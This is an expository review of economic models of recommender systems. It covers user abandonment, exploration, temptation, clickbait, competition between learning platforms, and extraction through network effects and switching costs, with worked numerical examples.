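A newsletter's operator earns more by sending more advertisements, which readers dislike. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) gives a simple model of this conflict. At each step, a platform chooses a level x, such as the number of emails to send, and earns r(x), which normally rises with x. Each user has a hidden tolerance θ and leaves permanently once x exceeds it. The platform knows only the distribution of tolerance across users, F(x), which is the share whose tolerance is below x.

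One might expect the platform to start with a low x and raise it step by step for as long as the user stays. Johari and Schmit prove that it does best to use the same x from the beginning, namely the one that maximises

r(x)(1 − F(x)),

the reward multiplied by the share of users who will put up with it. To see why, suppose the platform plans to use a level y today and a higher level z tomorrow. A user whose tolerance is below y leaves today under either level. Tomorrow, the platform will know only that the user's tolerance is at least y, and the plan implies that z is the best choice for such a user. It might as well use z today.

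If r(x) = x and tolerance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the platform maximises x(1 − x) and chooses x = 0.5. Half of the users leave at once and the others stay for ever. The discount factor makes no difference, so a platform that cares about the distant future drives away as many users as one that doesn't.

This counts against the simplest version of the bait-and-switch conjecture. A platform gains nothing by treating users gently at first if they will tolerate no more later than they do at the start. For the conjecture to hold, something must raise users' tolerance after they join, such as a growing benefit from other users.

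The threat of leaving is more effective when tolerance changes from moment to moment. If each user's tolerance is drawn afresh at every step, the platform risks losing everyone again and again. Johari and Schmit show that it should then maximise

r(x)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ(1 − F(x))).

In the same example, valuing future business now lowers the platform's best x a great deal, from 0.5 if it ignores the future to 0.24 with γ = 0.9 and 0.09 with γ = 0.99.

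Real people presumably have a fairly stable tolerance as well as good and bad days. For this mixed case, Johari and Schmit find that the best policy generally raises x over time, although a constant x does nearly as well when the daily variation is very small or very large. The platform takes more from long-standing users because having stayed suggests that they are tolerant. A service could therefore get gradually worse for its users without any network effect or switching cost. This is another reason to include a control population without network effects when testing the conjecture.

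The newsletter operator in Wang and colleagues' model has an advantage over this platform because it can tell from readers' reactions how patient they are. It could send more advertisements while a reader is patient and fewer when the reader is about to leave. The reader would stay subscribed, but the operator would consider the reader's interests only as much as it needed to keep the subscription.

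### Turning down one recommendation at a time

In the model of Besbes and colleagues, users can respond to a bad recommendation by turning down both recommended items for one round, without leaving for good. The Always Popular Policy (APP) recommends two popular items every time. The exploring policy, Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations (PEAR), starts with one popular and one niche item and drops the niche item if the user does not seem to be an enthusiast.

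A small case shows how both work. Let a popular item have an average value of 1 for everybody, and a niche item a value of 9 for one user in ten and −1 for the rest. If the two recommended items have average values V₁ and V₂, the model gives the probability that the user takes one of them as

(e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂),

and the user's expected utility as ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂). The 1 in both formulas is e⁰ and stands for the outside option, with its average value of 0.

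| Items recommended | User | Probability of taking one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 0.845 | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Enthusiast | 0.9999 | 9.00 |
| One popular, one niche | Anyone else | 0.755 | 1.41 |

In the first round, PEAR gets less engagement than APP (0.780 against 0.845 on average) but gives more utility (2.17 against 1.86). It quickly learns which users are enthusiasts, because they nearly always pick the niche item and other users pick it only 9% of the time. After one niche pick, the probability that the user is an enthusiast rises from 10% to 55%, and after any other choice it falls below 0.01%. Enthusiasts continue to see their niche item, while ordinary users soon see only popular items again, after the platform has lost about a tenth of a click on each of them. With a discount factor of 0.99, PEAR ends up with about 38% more utility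 than APP and nearly 2% more engagement.

In this case, a platform that cared only about engagement would still do better to explore. Besbes and colleagues prove that APP maximises engagement only when the share of enthusiasts is below a threshold, which depends on the discount factor and the value of the popular item. By the formulas above, PEAR produces more engagement than APP once enthusiasts exceed about 0.6% of users if the discount factor is 0.99, or about 6% if it is 0.9. Engagement and utility therefore conflict in this model only when tastes are quite rare or the platform is quite impatient.

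The percentages that Besbes and colleagues report are for the limit in which enthusiasts become vanishingly rare. PEAR then reduces engagement by 1.2% at a discount factor of 0.9 and by 0.011% at 0.999, while raising utility by 51.1% and 53.7%, so APP provides about a third less utility than PEAR. The loss of engagement shrinks as the discount factor rises because the experiment ends after a round or so and its effect is averaged over a longer future. The gain in utility persists however rare enthusiasts are, because each gains roughly 1/p per round, where p is their share of users, and this averages to about 1 per user.

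Besbes and colleagues also tested a cruder policy that needs no knowledge of how tastes are distributed. It recommends a mixed pair for a fixed number of rounds, then only the type the user picked more often. They let the value of niche items vary continuously across users, and again found that APP was better for engagement and worse for utility when few people liked niche items. For a patient platform, engagement differed only slightly, while the difference in utility was large.

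The freedom to refuse protects users in this model, because no recommendation can leave them worse off than having none. Even an ordinary user who is offered two niche items has an expected utility of 0.55, compared with 0 for the outside option alone, since one of the items occasionally appeals. But the platform can't learn from refusals what it is failing to offer. An enthusiast under APP takes a popular item as often as everyone else, and the engagement data gives the platform no way to detect the 7 units of utility this user is missing.

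### Staying against one's own interest

Users in the models above never choose something that is worse for them than the alternative. Anwar and colleagues drop this assumption. Each item has an enrichment u, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. The outside option has both as well. The user picks whatever has the highest choice score,

λu + (1 − λ)v,

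where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user puts on enrichment. With λ = 1, the user chooses as in a standard model. In their simulations, Anwar and colleagues set λ at around 0.25 for most users.

Anwar and colleagues' examples include the student who ought to be revising and a user who would otherwise be gambling online. If λ = 0.25, revising has an enrichment of 8 and no temptation, and gambling has an enrichment of −4 and a temptation of 6, then the choice scores are 2 for revising and 3.5 for gambling. The numbers are invented, but the three videos in the table come from Anwar and colleagues.

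| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | What the student gains | What the gambler gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 4 | 1 | 1.75 | 8 (revises) | −4 (gambles) |
| Popular science show | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 (watches) | 3 (watches) |
| Cat video | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | 1 (watches) | 1 (watches) |

Neither the student nor the gambler will watch the lecture. Recommending it is therefore best for the student, who will revise instead, and worst for the gambler, who will go to the casino. The popular science show would keep the gambler away from the casino, but it would also keep the student from an evening's revision. A platform that maximises engagement has no reason to distinguish between the two users, since the cat video has the highest choice score for both.

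Anwar and colleagues prove that, to maximise what users gain on and off the platform, a recommender should choose the item with the highest value of

(probability that the user takes it) × (its enrichment) + (probability that the user doesn't) × (expected enrichment of the outside option).

The platform can do this round by round, without planning ahead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. In practice, the platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from clicks and ratings, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate an item than when they choose one. It would also have to ask users how worthwhile their time off the platform is.

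In simulations with 1,000 users, this rule did better than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation. When the platform's items were generally more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, recommending by clicks beat recommending by enrichment because it kept users away from worse pastimes. When the platform's items were more tempting and less enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks or ratings mostly made users worse off. The simulations favour the rule because the simulated users chose exactly as it assumes. Payment studies have measured self-control problems among real social media users, but Anwar and colleagues did not have such data.

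In their model, users lack the protection they have in the model of Besbes and colleagues. An extra recommendation can do unlimited harm if it is tempting enough for the user to take and bad enough once taken. The user can leave at any time, so a platform at risk of losing the user has to make its items appealing, but it can do so by adding temptation as well as enrichment.

### Content that is just good enough

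Even users who judge perfectly may gain nothing from a platform they could leave. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study what happens when the people who make the content respond to how the platform ranks it. Each creator decides how much quality q to put into an item and how many "gaming tricks" g, such as a misleading headline or an outburst of anger. In their simplest example, engagement is q + g, so the platform can't tell quality from tricks. Tricks cost creators less than quality does. The user's utility is

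q − g/t + α,

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of an item made without any effort. The outside option is worth 0. The platform recommends the most engaging item among those whose utility to the user is at least 0, since the user would refuse anything worse. In a version of the model about clickbait videos, a user whose utility falls below 0 quits the platform.

If tricks are free and all users are alike, a creator whose item gives users utility above 0 can overtake the others by adding tricks, which raise engagement. Creators therefore keep adding tricks until users are indifferent between the item and their outside option. With α = 1 and t = 1, for example, an item of quality 0.5 will contain tricks of 1.5, and its utility is 0. If the platform instead picked at random among acceptable items, neither quality nor tricks would improve a creator's chances. Creators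 would then make no effort, and users would get a utility of α = 1.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when users are alike and α is above 0, engagement-based ranking always leaves them worse off than random recommendation, even if tricks take effort. If α is 0 or less, users gain nothing under either. The result therefore depends on effortless content being better than the outside option. It also depends on users being alike. With two types of user, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases in which engagement-based ranking is better than random recommendation and cases in which it is worse. It is better in their example where the two types are fairly similar, probably because content that the less tolerant users will just accept leaves the more tolerant ones better off than their outside option would.

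In the simplest case, users are not locked in and make no mistakes, and none of them leave, yet they get no more from the platform than they could get elsewhere. The platform collects the engagement, and creators' competition for its recommendations uses up the benefit users would otherwise have had. This happens from the start, so it is not a bait-and-switch. A platform can therefore have high retention while giving its users almost no net benefit.

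Empirical support for the model is limited. The model predicts that higher-quality items also contain more tricks, because creators need quality to make up for the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using the anger of a tweet's author as a measure of tricks and the number of favourites as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 for tweets in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. Favourites are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that angry tweets attract more of them. The analysis does not test the comparison with random recommendation.

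It might be in a platform's own interest to abandon engagement-based ranking. When users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by quality can produce more engagement because it changes what creators make. Immorlica and colleagues find this for a case with two creators and free tricks, and they acknowledge that platforms often cannot observe quality directly. When users are identical, engagement-based ranking yields at least as much engagement as ranking by quality, so the platform has no such incentive.

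### What the right to leave guarantees

Users who know what a recommendation and their outside option are worth to them, and who can refuse without penalty, will never accept less than W. This holds whatever the recommender has learned and however heavily it discounts the future. The guarantee is weak for people with poor alternatives. The models of Besbes and colleagues and of Immorlica and colleagues show how much benefit above W a platform can fail to provide without losing any users.

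If users are tempted, the guarantee applies to their choice score instead of their utility. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the enrichment and temptation of the item a user takes, and uₒ and vₒ those of the outside option. The item must have at least as high a choice score as the outside option, from which it follows that

uₒ − uᵢ ≤ ((1 − λ)/λ) × (vᵢ − vₒ).

The left side is what the user loses by staying. With λ = 0.9, this loss is at most a ninth of the difference in temptation, so leaving is still a fairly good safeguard. With λ = 0.25, it can be up to three times the difference. In the example of the student and the cat video, the limit is 18 and the actual loss is 7. A recommender that finds more tempting items raises the limit, and the user's freedom to leave doesn't prevent this.

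When users can learn a service's quality only by using it, the option to leave protects them only after they have been harmed. In Johari and Schmit's model, a user leaves after one excessive email, which limits the harm to a single step, but the user also loses the service. In the example with x = 0.5, half of the users give up a newsletter that many of them would have kept at a lower x. The platform accepts this loss because it earns enough from the users who stay.

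All these models begin with a user who has already arrived, so they do not explain how a recommender attracts people. As long as W is fixed, a platform slightly better than nothing has no reason to improve for users who would stay anyway. A rival with a better offer would raise W.

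## Models of recommenders that compete while they learn

A rival raises W only if users think it worth moving to, and a recommender needs users in order to become good. If two shops sell the same radio, a shop that loses a customer still has equally good radios and can win the customer back by cutting its price. When a user leaves a recommender, the firm loses some revenue and also the data that would have improved its service to everyone else. *Competing bandits: learning under competition* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) therefore treats users as customers, as sources of data, and as people who choose between firms in their own interest.

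Older economic models of firms that experiment while they compete deal mostly with prices. Aridor and colleagues point out that in some of these models, a firm can attract more or fewer customers to a new product but cannot change the product. A recommender, by contrast, selects what its users try, which determines what it learns. The newer models leave prices out, which suits services that are free to use.

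### Users who notice every difference

Exploration can give some users worse recommendations but help the firm make better ones later. In an example with invented numbers, a firm can recommend a familiar item, worth 1 to every user, or a new one. With probability 1/4 the new item is good, meaning it is worth 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise, or 2 on average. With probability 3/4 it is bad and always worth 0. Before anyone tries it, its expected value is 0.5, so a user who gets it loses 0.5 on average compared with the familiar item. But once a user gets a 4 from it, the firm knows that the item is good and can give later users 2 on average instead of 1.

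Mansour and colleagues model the same kind of contest as the simulations of Aridor and colleagues, in which two firms commit to their algorithms in advance and each user visits one firm once. In Mansour and colleagues' model, however, users calculate what reward to expect from each firm instead of going by reputation. They know both algorithms and their own place in the queue, but not how earlier users fared.

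Suppose every user goes to the firm with the higher expected reward, however small the difference. A greedy firm recommends the familiar item. If its rival plans to try the new item on its first user, that user can expect 0.5 from the rival and 1 from the greedy firm, and so chooses the greedy firm. The next user faces the same choice because the rival has still served nobody, so the rival never gets to try the new item.

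Mansour and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any set of options, under mild assumptions. The greedy algorithm gives each user the highest expected reward given the evidence so far, so a firm that uses a different algorithm must offer somebody less. The first user who might receive the worse offer chooses the greedy firm. That user's data can only improve the greedy firm's service, while the other firm learns nothing, so all later users choose the greedy firm too. The game has only one Nash equilibrium (a pair of algorithms from which neither firm can gain by switching alone), in which both firms are greedy. In the example, nobody ever sees the new item, even if it is good.

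Users who always choose the firm that looks better also magnify small advantages. If they are slightly more likely to choose one firm when the two look equal, that firm can use the greedy algorithm to win all but the first few users, whatever the other firm does. If they always choose that firm in a tie, it can win every user by recommending the same item every time, without learning anything.

### How the strength of competition matters

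Competition is milder if some users pick a firm at random. Mansour and colleagues prove that a firm with a sufficiently better algorithm then eventually wins every user who compares firms.

The firm with the better algorithm can take a long time to win. A good bandit algorithm's expected loss on its nth user, compared with the best option, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and a cruder algorithm's in proportion to 1/∛n. If one user in ten chooses a firm at random and the losses equal these fractions exactly, the theorem guarantees the better firm's win only from about the four-millionth user onwards. The theorem's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the better firm may win much earlier. In the simulations of Aridor and colleagues, it was well ahead after 10,000 users.

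Even when some users choose a firm at random, the firm that learns faster does not always win. A firm can copy its rival's algorithm but make the greedy choice for a fixed share of its users. Those users get better service on average, so everyone who compares the two firms prefers the copy. Mansour and colleagues prove that the copy wins all of these users even if it discards the data from its greedy choices, as long as it still collects data from more users than the rival does. If one user in ten chooses at random, the winner serves 95% of users and the loser 5%, so the copy could make the greedy choice for 94% of its users and still win.

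Any algorithm that explores is vulnerable to this tactic. As a result, if firms can choose any algorithm, there is usually no pair that both would keep. If they can choose only from a few standard algorithms, and one is much better than the rest, both choose it.

Mansour and colleagues also consider users whose probability of choosing a firm rises smoothly with its lead in quality. A slightly worse firm then keeps nearly half of the users, so it can experiment without losing many of them. The firm with the better algorithm comes out ahead under weaker conditions, but with only slightly more than half of the users. If users ignore quality, a better algorithm attracts no extra users, so a firm has no reason to adopt one.

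The incentive to explore is thus greatest when competition is moderate. Economists have long described a similar "inverted U" between competition and innovation, which they usually explain by saying that a firm under pressure may not recover what it spends on research. In this model the firm spends nothing to explore, but it loses users who avoid being part of an experiment.

The strength of competition here means how closely users compare two firms, not the number of firms. The theorems do not show that users would be better off with one firm. Mansour and colleagues do remark that a monopolist that gained more when its users' rewards rose would choose the best algorithm, and would learn faster than two firms that split the data. A monopolist that cared only about the number of users would have no motive to choose the best algorithm.

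### What competition guarantees to users who stay

Whether the greedy outcome is bad for users depends on how long they use the service. Someone who visits once gets the best service the evidence allows and has no reason to accept an experiment for the benefit of later visitors. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) describes the same conflict on a single platform. A daily user, however, may later benefit from the recommender's experiments.

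Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, model two platforms competing for N users with the same tastes. The platforms first commit to bandit algorithms. Each user then chooses a platform and stays with it for the whole period, receiving one recommendation at every step. A user's utility is the sum of the rewards, discounted if users are impatient. Each platform tries to attract as many users as possible.

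Jagadeesan and colleagues write R_A(n) for a user's expected utility on a platform that runs algorithm A and learns only from the data of its n users, including this one. For a given pair of platform algorithms, they define the user quality level as the utility of the worst-off user when no user would gain by switching platforms alone. If users could divide between the platforms in more than one such way, the level is the lowest utility across these divisions.

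The familiar and the new item can illustrate both quantities. Let the period last nine days, with no discounting. On the first day a platform shows the new item to each of its users with probability x. From the second day on, it shows everyone whichever item looks better, which is the new item if any user got a 4 from it and the familiar one otherwise. Jagadeesan and colleagues use the same kind of problem, with one risky and one safe option, but let platforms go on experimenting. In this simpler version,

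R(n) = 9 − 0.5x + 2(1 − (1 − x/2)ⁿ).

The 9 is the value of the familiar item over nine days, and 0.5x is each user's expected loss from the experiment. The 2 is the expected gain from a new item, which has a 1/4 probability of being good and, if good, adds 1 a day for eight days. The last bracket is the probability that at least one of the n users discovers a good item.

| Probability x of being shown the new item | Utility of a lone user | Utility of each of ten users | Chance that ten users discover a good item |
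|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0% |
| 6.1% | 9.03 | 9.50 | 27% |
| 14.8% | 9.07 | 10.00 | 54% |
| 56.6% | 9.28 | 10.65 | 96% |
| 100% | 9.50 | 10.50 | 99.9% |

A lone user does best when the platform always tries the new item, which gives a payoff of 9.5. Ten users do best when the platform tries it 56.6% of the time, which gives each a payoff of 10.65, because one successful trial helps all of them and some don't have to take part in the experiment.

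When the market has only one user, platforms compete as shops do. If both offer less than 9.5, the platform without the user can win the user over by switching to the best algorithm. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in equilibrium a single user always gets max R_A(1), the highest utility any available algorithm can give a lone user.

### A large user base and a poorer algorithm

With ten users, competition guarantees much less. Each user's data improves the service for the others, so in equilibrium all ten gather on the same platform. Suppose they are on platform 1, which shows the new item with a probability of only 6.1% and gives each of them 9.50. Platform 2 runs the algorithm that is best for ten. A user who moved there alone would be its only source of data and would get 9.28. Nobody moves, although all ten would get 10.65 if they moved together. In general, everyone can stay on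 platform 1 if

R_A₁(N) ≥ R_A₂(1),

where A₁ and A₂ are the two platforms' algorithms. This can hold even if A₂ is better than A₁ for every number of users.

A rival can offer the first user who switches at most max R_A(1), which is 9.5 in this example. If platform 1 gave its users less than that, platform 2 could win them with an algorithm that always tries the new item. If platform 1 gives them more, it keeps them. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the user quality levels possible in equilibrium are exactly those from max R_A(1) to max R_A(N), or 9.5 to 10.65 in the example. The proof requires that each algorithm's service never gets worse as users join, and that platforms have a wide enough choice of algorithms.

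In the equilibria that Jagadeesan and colleagues construct, both platforms run the same algorithm, and neither switches to a better one because all the users might still gather on the other platform. They assume that platforms judge an algorithm by this worst case. Judging by the best case would not help users, because any algorithm that both platforms had adopted would then be an equilibrium, including one that never tries the new item.

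A larger market widens the gap between the best and the worst outcome. With 100 users, the best algorithm gives each of them 10.94, but the floor is still 9.5. A platform that has all 100 can reach this floor by showing the new item with a probability of about 0.6%. It needs roughly as many trials in total as the platform with ten users, so each user loses less to these trials and the platform can explore far less.

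The outcome a market reaches may depend on which platform opens first. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that if platform 1 opens shortly before platform 2, it already has all the users and needs to give them only max R_A(1) to keep them. They add that the problem gets worse if platform 1 has had time to collect data. This fits the simulations of Aridor and colleagues, in which an incumbent's data gave it a large advantage over a newcomer.

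In the condition for staying, v + b(n) ≥ W, b(n) is the value a user gets from the other users' data. On the platform with the 6.1% algorithm, a user alone would get 9.03, so the other nine users' data are worth 0.47 to each user. W is 9.5, the most a rival could offer someone who moved alone. A platform with ten users and the best algorithm could therefore reduce each user's total by up to 1.15, for instance by adding advertisements, before anyone had a reason to leave alone. Platforms in the model do not do this because they gain nothing from it. Jagadeesan and colleagues note only that advertising revenue could push a market towards the lower quality levels, and that concern for reputation could push it towards the higher ones.

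### Sharing data and leaving the experiments to others

Policy reports have proposed that platforms share data, so that a newcomer would not start without any. Jagadeesan and colleagues model this by letting both platforms learn from all N users. A large user base then no longer makes up for a poor algorithm, but users have a reason to free-ride, because they can benefit from experiments on other people without taking part.

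Suppose that both platforms in the example use the 56.6% algorithm, which is best for ten users. A user who is shown the new item loses 0.5 on average. If nobody else tried the item, the trial would bring this user an average of 1 in later rewards. But the other nine users will discover a good item with 95% probability anyway, so the user's own trial brings only 0.05. Each user would therefore be better off on a platform that left the trials to the other users.

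To keep its users, a platform must experiment less, until the person who undergoes a trial gains at least as much from it as they lose. This happens at x = 14.8%, when the other nine users would miss a good item half of the time. Each user then gets 10.00, compared with 9.5 in the worst equilibrium with separate data and 10.65 in the best.

The full model behaves like the example in this respect. For a problem with one risky and one safe option and no discounting, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that data sharing leads to a single quality level whenever both platforms choose the same algorithm, and that this level lies strictly between max R_A(1) and max R_A(N). With discounting, they prove that the level is at least max R_A(1) and below max R_A(N). The proofs draw on older economics work about groups of people who experiment side by side. They cover specially constructed cases, so free-riding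 may matter less in other problems.

Data sharing therefore helps users if the market would otherwise have settled on a poor equilibrium, and harms them if it would have settled on a good one. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that steering a market towards its best equilibrium would help users more than data sharing would, but they do not say how a regulator could do that.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

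#### Patience and coordination

The gap between max R_A(1) and max R_A(N) exists only if users care about later rewards. If the example lasted a single day, the best recommendation would be the familiar item however many users a platform had, and competing platforms would recommend it. Jagadeesan and colleagues use this to reconcile their results with those of Mansour and colleagues, whose greedy equilibrium is what users who care only about immediate rewards would want. The argument applies to platforms that start with equal data. An incumbent that has already learned more can offer even an impatient user something better today.

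The floor of max R_A(1) also requires users to gather on one platform. If both platforms use the 6.1% algorithm and each of the ten users chooses between them by coin toss, the data are split and a user gets 9.28 on average. No user can do better by choosing differently, because the two platforms are identical. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that quality can fall below the floor in this way.

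#### Freedom to switch

Letting users move during the period would probably eliminate some of the poor equilibria. With the 6.1% algorithm, there is a 53% chance that none of the ten users sees the new item on the first day. In that case, each user who stays can expect 8 from the remaining eight days. A rival that tried the item on a newcomer would give that person 8.38 on average, so all ten have a reason to leave if they know that nobody has tried it. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that switching would not change their results when platforms share data. They leave the case of separate data to future work, partly because it is unclear what users who switch would know.

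A firm can keep its advantage in data even when users make a fresh choice each time. In the model of Mansour and colleagues, every new user is free to pick the firm that has fallen behind, but if all users compare the firms without error, none of them ever picks it.

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, describe a related trap when users have different tastes and choose a platform again at every visit. With probability τ, a user goes to a favourite platform out of habit or loyalty, or because of network effects. Otherwise, the user goes to the platform that makes the most accurate predictions for them. Each platform learns only from the users it gets. As it adapts to them, it may become worse for everyone else, who then have less reason to visit and supply it with data. Narang and colleagues prove that if τ is at least one half, a platform's predictions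 can end up arbitrarily poor for the population as a whole, even though there is a model that would serve the population well.

Such a platform may serve its own users well, but it would serve people who might want to leave a rival for it poorly, because it has learned little about people like them. Their W is therefore lower than it could be, which gives the rival more room for extraction. That last step is an inference, since the platforms in this model only try to predict well. Narang and colleagues propose that a platform should query its rivals' recommenders and learn from the answers. They show that this works if the platform queries a known market leader, or if most of its rivals predict well for the whole population. Their experiments with film ratings, census records and product reviews, in which some of the data are synthetic, support the remedy. The model fixes users' favourites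 in advance, so it does not explain how a platform acquires a loyal following or what it does with one.

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) drops the single choice altogether and has a software agent query several platforms for each request.

#### What platforms want and what users know

The theorems of Mansour and colleagues mostly still hold if a firm's income depends on its users' rewards as well as on their number, provided that income never falls when rewards rise. An advertiser-funded platform that earns more by making its service worse does not meet this condition. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, platforms with such an income would have a reason to move towards the bottom of the range. That bottom, 9.5, might not hold either, because it depends on a rival that would rather serve users on those terms than have none. If a service that good cost more to provide than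 its users brought in, no rival would offer it.

Both models also assume that the reward a platform learns from is the user's own utility. A platform with many users that observes only clicks would use their data to get better at attracting clicks. If users choose partly on temptation, as in Anwar and colleagues' model, competition would protect the service's appeal rather than its value to them.

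Users must also be able to work out what each algorithm will give them, including one they have never tried. Real users can be badly wrong about this. For example, Allcott and colleagues found that people who were paid to use Bing came to rate it more highly. A rival that users underestimate has to offer more than max R_A(1) to attract its first user, so an incumbent could keep its users while offering them less than the theoretical minimum.

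#### Promises

Users who cannot switch are guaranteed max R_A(1) only because the platform is committed to its algorithm. Without that commitment, the platform in the example could attract ten users by promising 10.65 and then show them whatever paid best for the rest of the nine days. The algorithms in both models, like those Aridor and colleagues simulated, do not depend on the platform's size, so no platform in these models can treat people well while it is small and worse once it has grown.

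## Models of extraction after users have joined

A platform that is not committed to an algorithm can choose each period how much to give its users, and it can give them less if they also benefit from each other's presence. A small example with invented numbers shows how much less.

### A constructed example

Suppose a service creates a value of 1 per period from each user. The user gets u of this, and the platform keeps 1 − u, for instance by showing advertisements. All users are alike, judge only the present period, and use the service if

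u + b·n ≥ w.

In the simplest form of the condition for staying, n is the share of people who had joined by the end of the previous period, b is what a user gains from having everyone else there, and w is the value of the outside option. Let w = 0.4 and b = 0.3.

At launch nobody has joined (n = 0), so the platform must give each user 0.4 and keeps 0.6. Once everyone has joined, the presence of the others is worth 0.3 to each user, so the platform needs to give only 0.1 and keeps 0.9. Carvalho conjectured this bait-and-switch, but here it follows from the assumptions rather than from anything a recommender has learned.

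| Situation | Least the platform must give (u) | What the platform keeps | User's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has joined yet | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Everyone has joined | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Everyone has joined, and this costs non-users 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Everyone has joined, and an empty rival offers u = 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| The same rival, and users can move together | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 |

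A user's total is 0.4 both before and after the switch. Users get less from the service but more from each other, and end up exactly as well off as they would be without the platform. The platform has captured the whole network benefit. A survey asking these users whether they were still satisfied would not detect the change, since only u has fallen.

Users can also end up worse off than if the platform had never existed. This happens if widespread adoption harms people who stay out, for example because their friends now arrange everything on the service. Payment studies have measured losses of this kind. If non-users lose 0.2, the outside option falls from 0.4 to 0.2 once everyone has joined. Users will then stay even if the platform sets u at −0.1, meaning its recommendations do more harm than good. No user would gain by leaving on their own, even though all of them would gain if the service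 closed.

A rival can make users better off even if it has no users yet. Suppose it passes on the full value of 1. Someone who moved there alone would get 1 but lose the 0.3 they gain from the others' company, so the incumbent has to give 0.7 to keep its users. If they could all move together, they would get 1.3 at the rival, and the incumbent would have to give 1. Users rarely have a way to coordinate such a move, but Victor Jiawei Zhang argues in an article listed in ProMarket's *The Digital Economy* that the 2025 ban on TikTok in the United States led users to act collectively and override network effects.

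The rival in the table never makes a loss. A rival that expected to keep the users it won would be willing to make one at first. Suppose the incumbent keeps t per user in each period. The rival must offer users 0.3 more than the incumbent does for one period, and can then keep t itself from that period on, so taking over is worth

t/(1 − γ) − 0.3

per user, where γ is the discount factor. The incumbent is safe only if t is at most 0.3(1 − γ), which is 0.03 when γ = 0.9. A patient rival with enough money would therefore reduce the incumbent's take by nine tenths, without any coordination among users. But it would have to offer them more than the service is worth, and a free service can do this only by paying people to join.

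### When extraction needs foresight

The platform in the first two rows of the table makes money from the beginning, so it would give 0.4 at launch and 0.1 later even if it cared only about the present period (γ = 0). It has to observe adoption, but it doesn't have to plan the switch. A fixed policy that didn't depend on whether users had joined would have to give 0.4 in both situations, because an offer of 0.1 at launch attracts nobody. A policy that kept learning might reach the lower level by giving slightly less each time as long as nobody left.

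Foresight matters when the first users cost more than they bring in. Let w = 1.2 and b = 0.6. The platform must now give 1.2 at launch, a loss of 0.2 per user. Once everyone has joined, it gives 0.6 and earns 0.4 in every later period. Attracting users pays if

−0.2 + 0.4γ/(1 − γ) > 0,

that is, if γ is greater than 1/3. A short-sighted platform would never attract anyone. But if it took over a service that already had users, it would extract from them just as a patient one would.

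A test of the conjecture therefore needs a high discount factor only if it is testing whether a recommender will make a sacrifice to win users. Extraction could appear at any discount factor, as long as serving the first users is already profitable and the recommender can observe how many have joined.

### Introductory bargains

Economists have studied the same pattern in prices. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods, and the customer faces a cost of switching after the first. Suppose the product costs 10 to supply in each period and switching costs 3. In the second period, the firm that has the customer can charge just under 13, since the rival cannot go below 10 without a loss. Both firms foresee this profit of 3, so they compete for the customer by cutting the first-period price to 7. The customer pays 20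 in total, the same as without switching costs.

The high second price therefore doesn't prove that the customer has lost overall. The customer doesn't have to foresee that price to be compensated for it, because far-sighted firms competing for new customers have already offered an introductory bargain. In the constructed example, the platform has no competitor at launch and gives new users only what they could get elsewhere, so they are never compensated for what it takes later. An unchanging outside option doesn't produce an introductory bargain the way competition for new users does.

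A version of the model with free entry gives the same formula as the case with a patient rival above. If future business counts for 0.9 as much as present business, after allowing for customers who disappear, new firms charge newcomers 7.3 and established firms charge their old customers 10.3. Old customers pay 3 more than new ones, but only 0.3 more than the product costs.

In practice, low introductory prices often don't fully compensate users for the higher prices they pay later. Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract people who will never become real customers. Firms may also spend their expected profits on marketing instead of on better offers. When there are network effects, firms compete hardest for the early adopters whom others will follow, so the people who get the bargain may not be the ones who later pay the high price. Klemperer thinks switching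 costs usually raise profits, but he finds little convincing empirical evidence on this.

The outcome also depends heavily on what users expect. In the constructed example, they assume that the network will be as large as it was in the previous period. Farrell and Klemperer cite a model by Radner and Sundararajan with the same assumption, in which a monopolist charges nothing until the network reaches its target size. They also cite work by Cabral, Salant and Woroch, in which buyers foresee the future correctly and prices sometimes fall over time instead of rising.

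How much firms must offer also depends on what users expect each other to choose. If users expect everyone to choose the service that offers most, firms must make good offers, as in the last row of the table. If they expect the past winner to win again, that firm can offer less. A firm may even keep the market because people believe it could outdo any rival, without having to do so. Klemperer mentions Microsoft as a possible example.

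These models are mostly about prices, but Farrell and Klemperer note that firms can exploit locked-in customers equally well through low quality. A contract that fixes the price gives little protection if quality is hard to specify. For example, the operator of a free recommender can promise to keep it free but can hardly promise that its feed will stay as good as it is today.

A large firm that must charge old and new customers the same price has more to gain from its existing customers than from new ones. It therefore charges more than smaller firms, which can then win the new customers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to make large market shares shrink. A personalised recommender can treat the two groups differently, so it can extract more from existing users while still competing with smaller rivals for new ones.

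### Doctorow's account of platform decay

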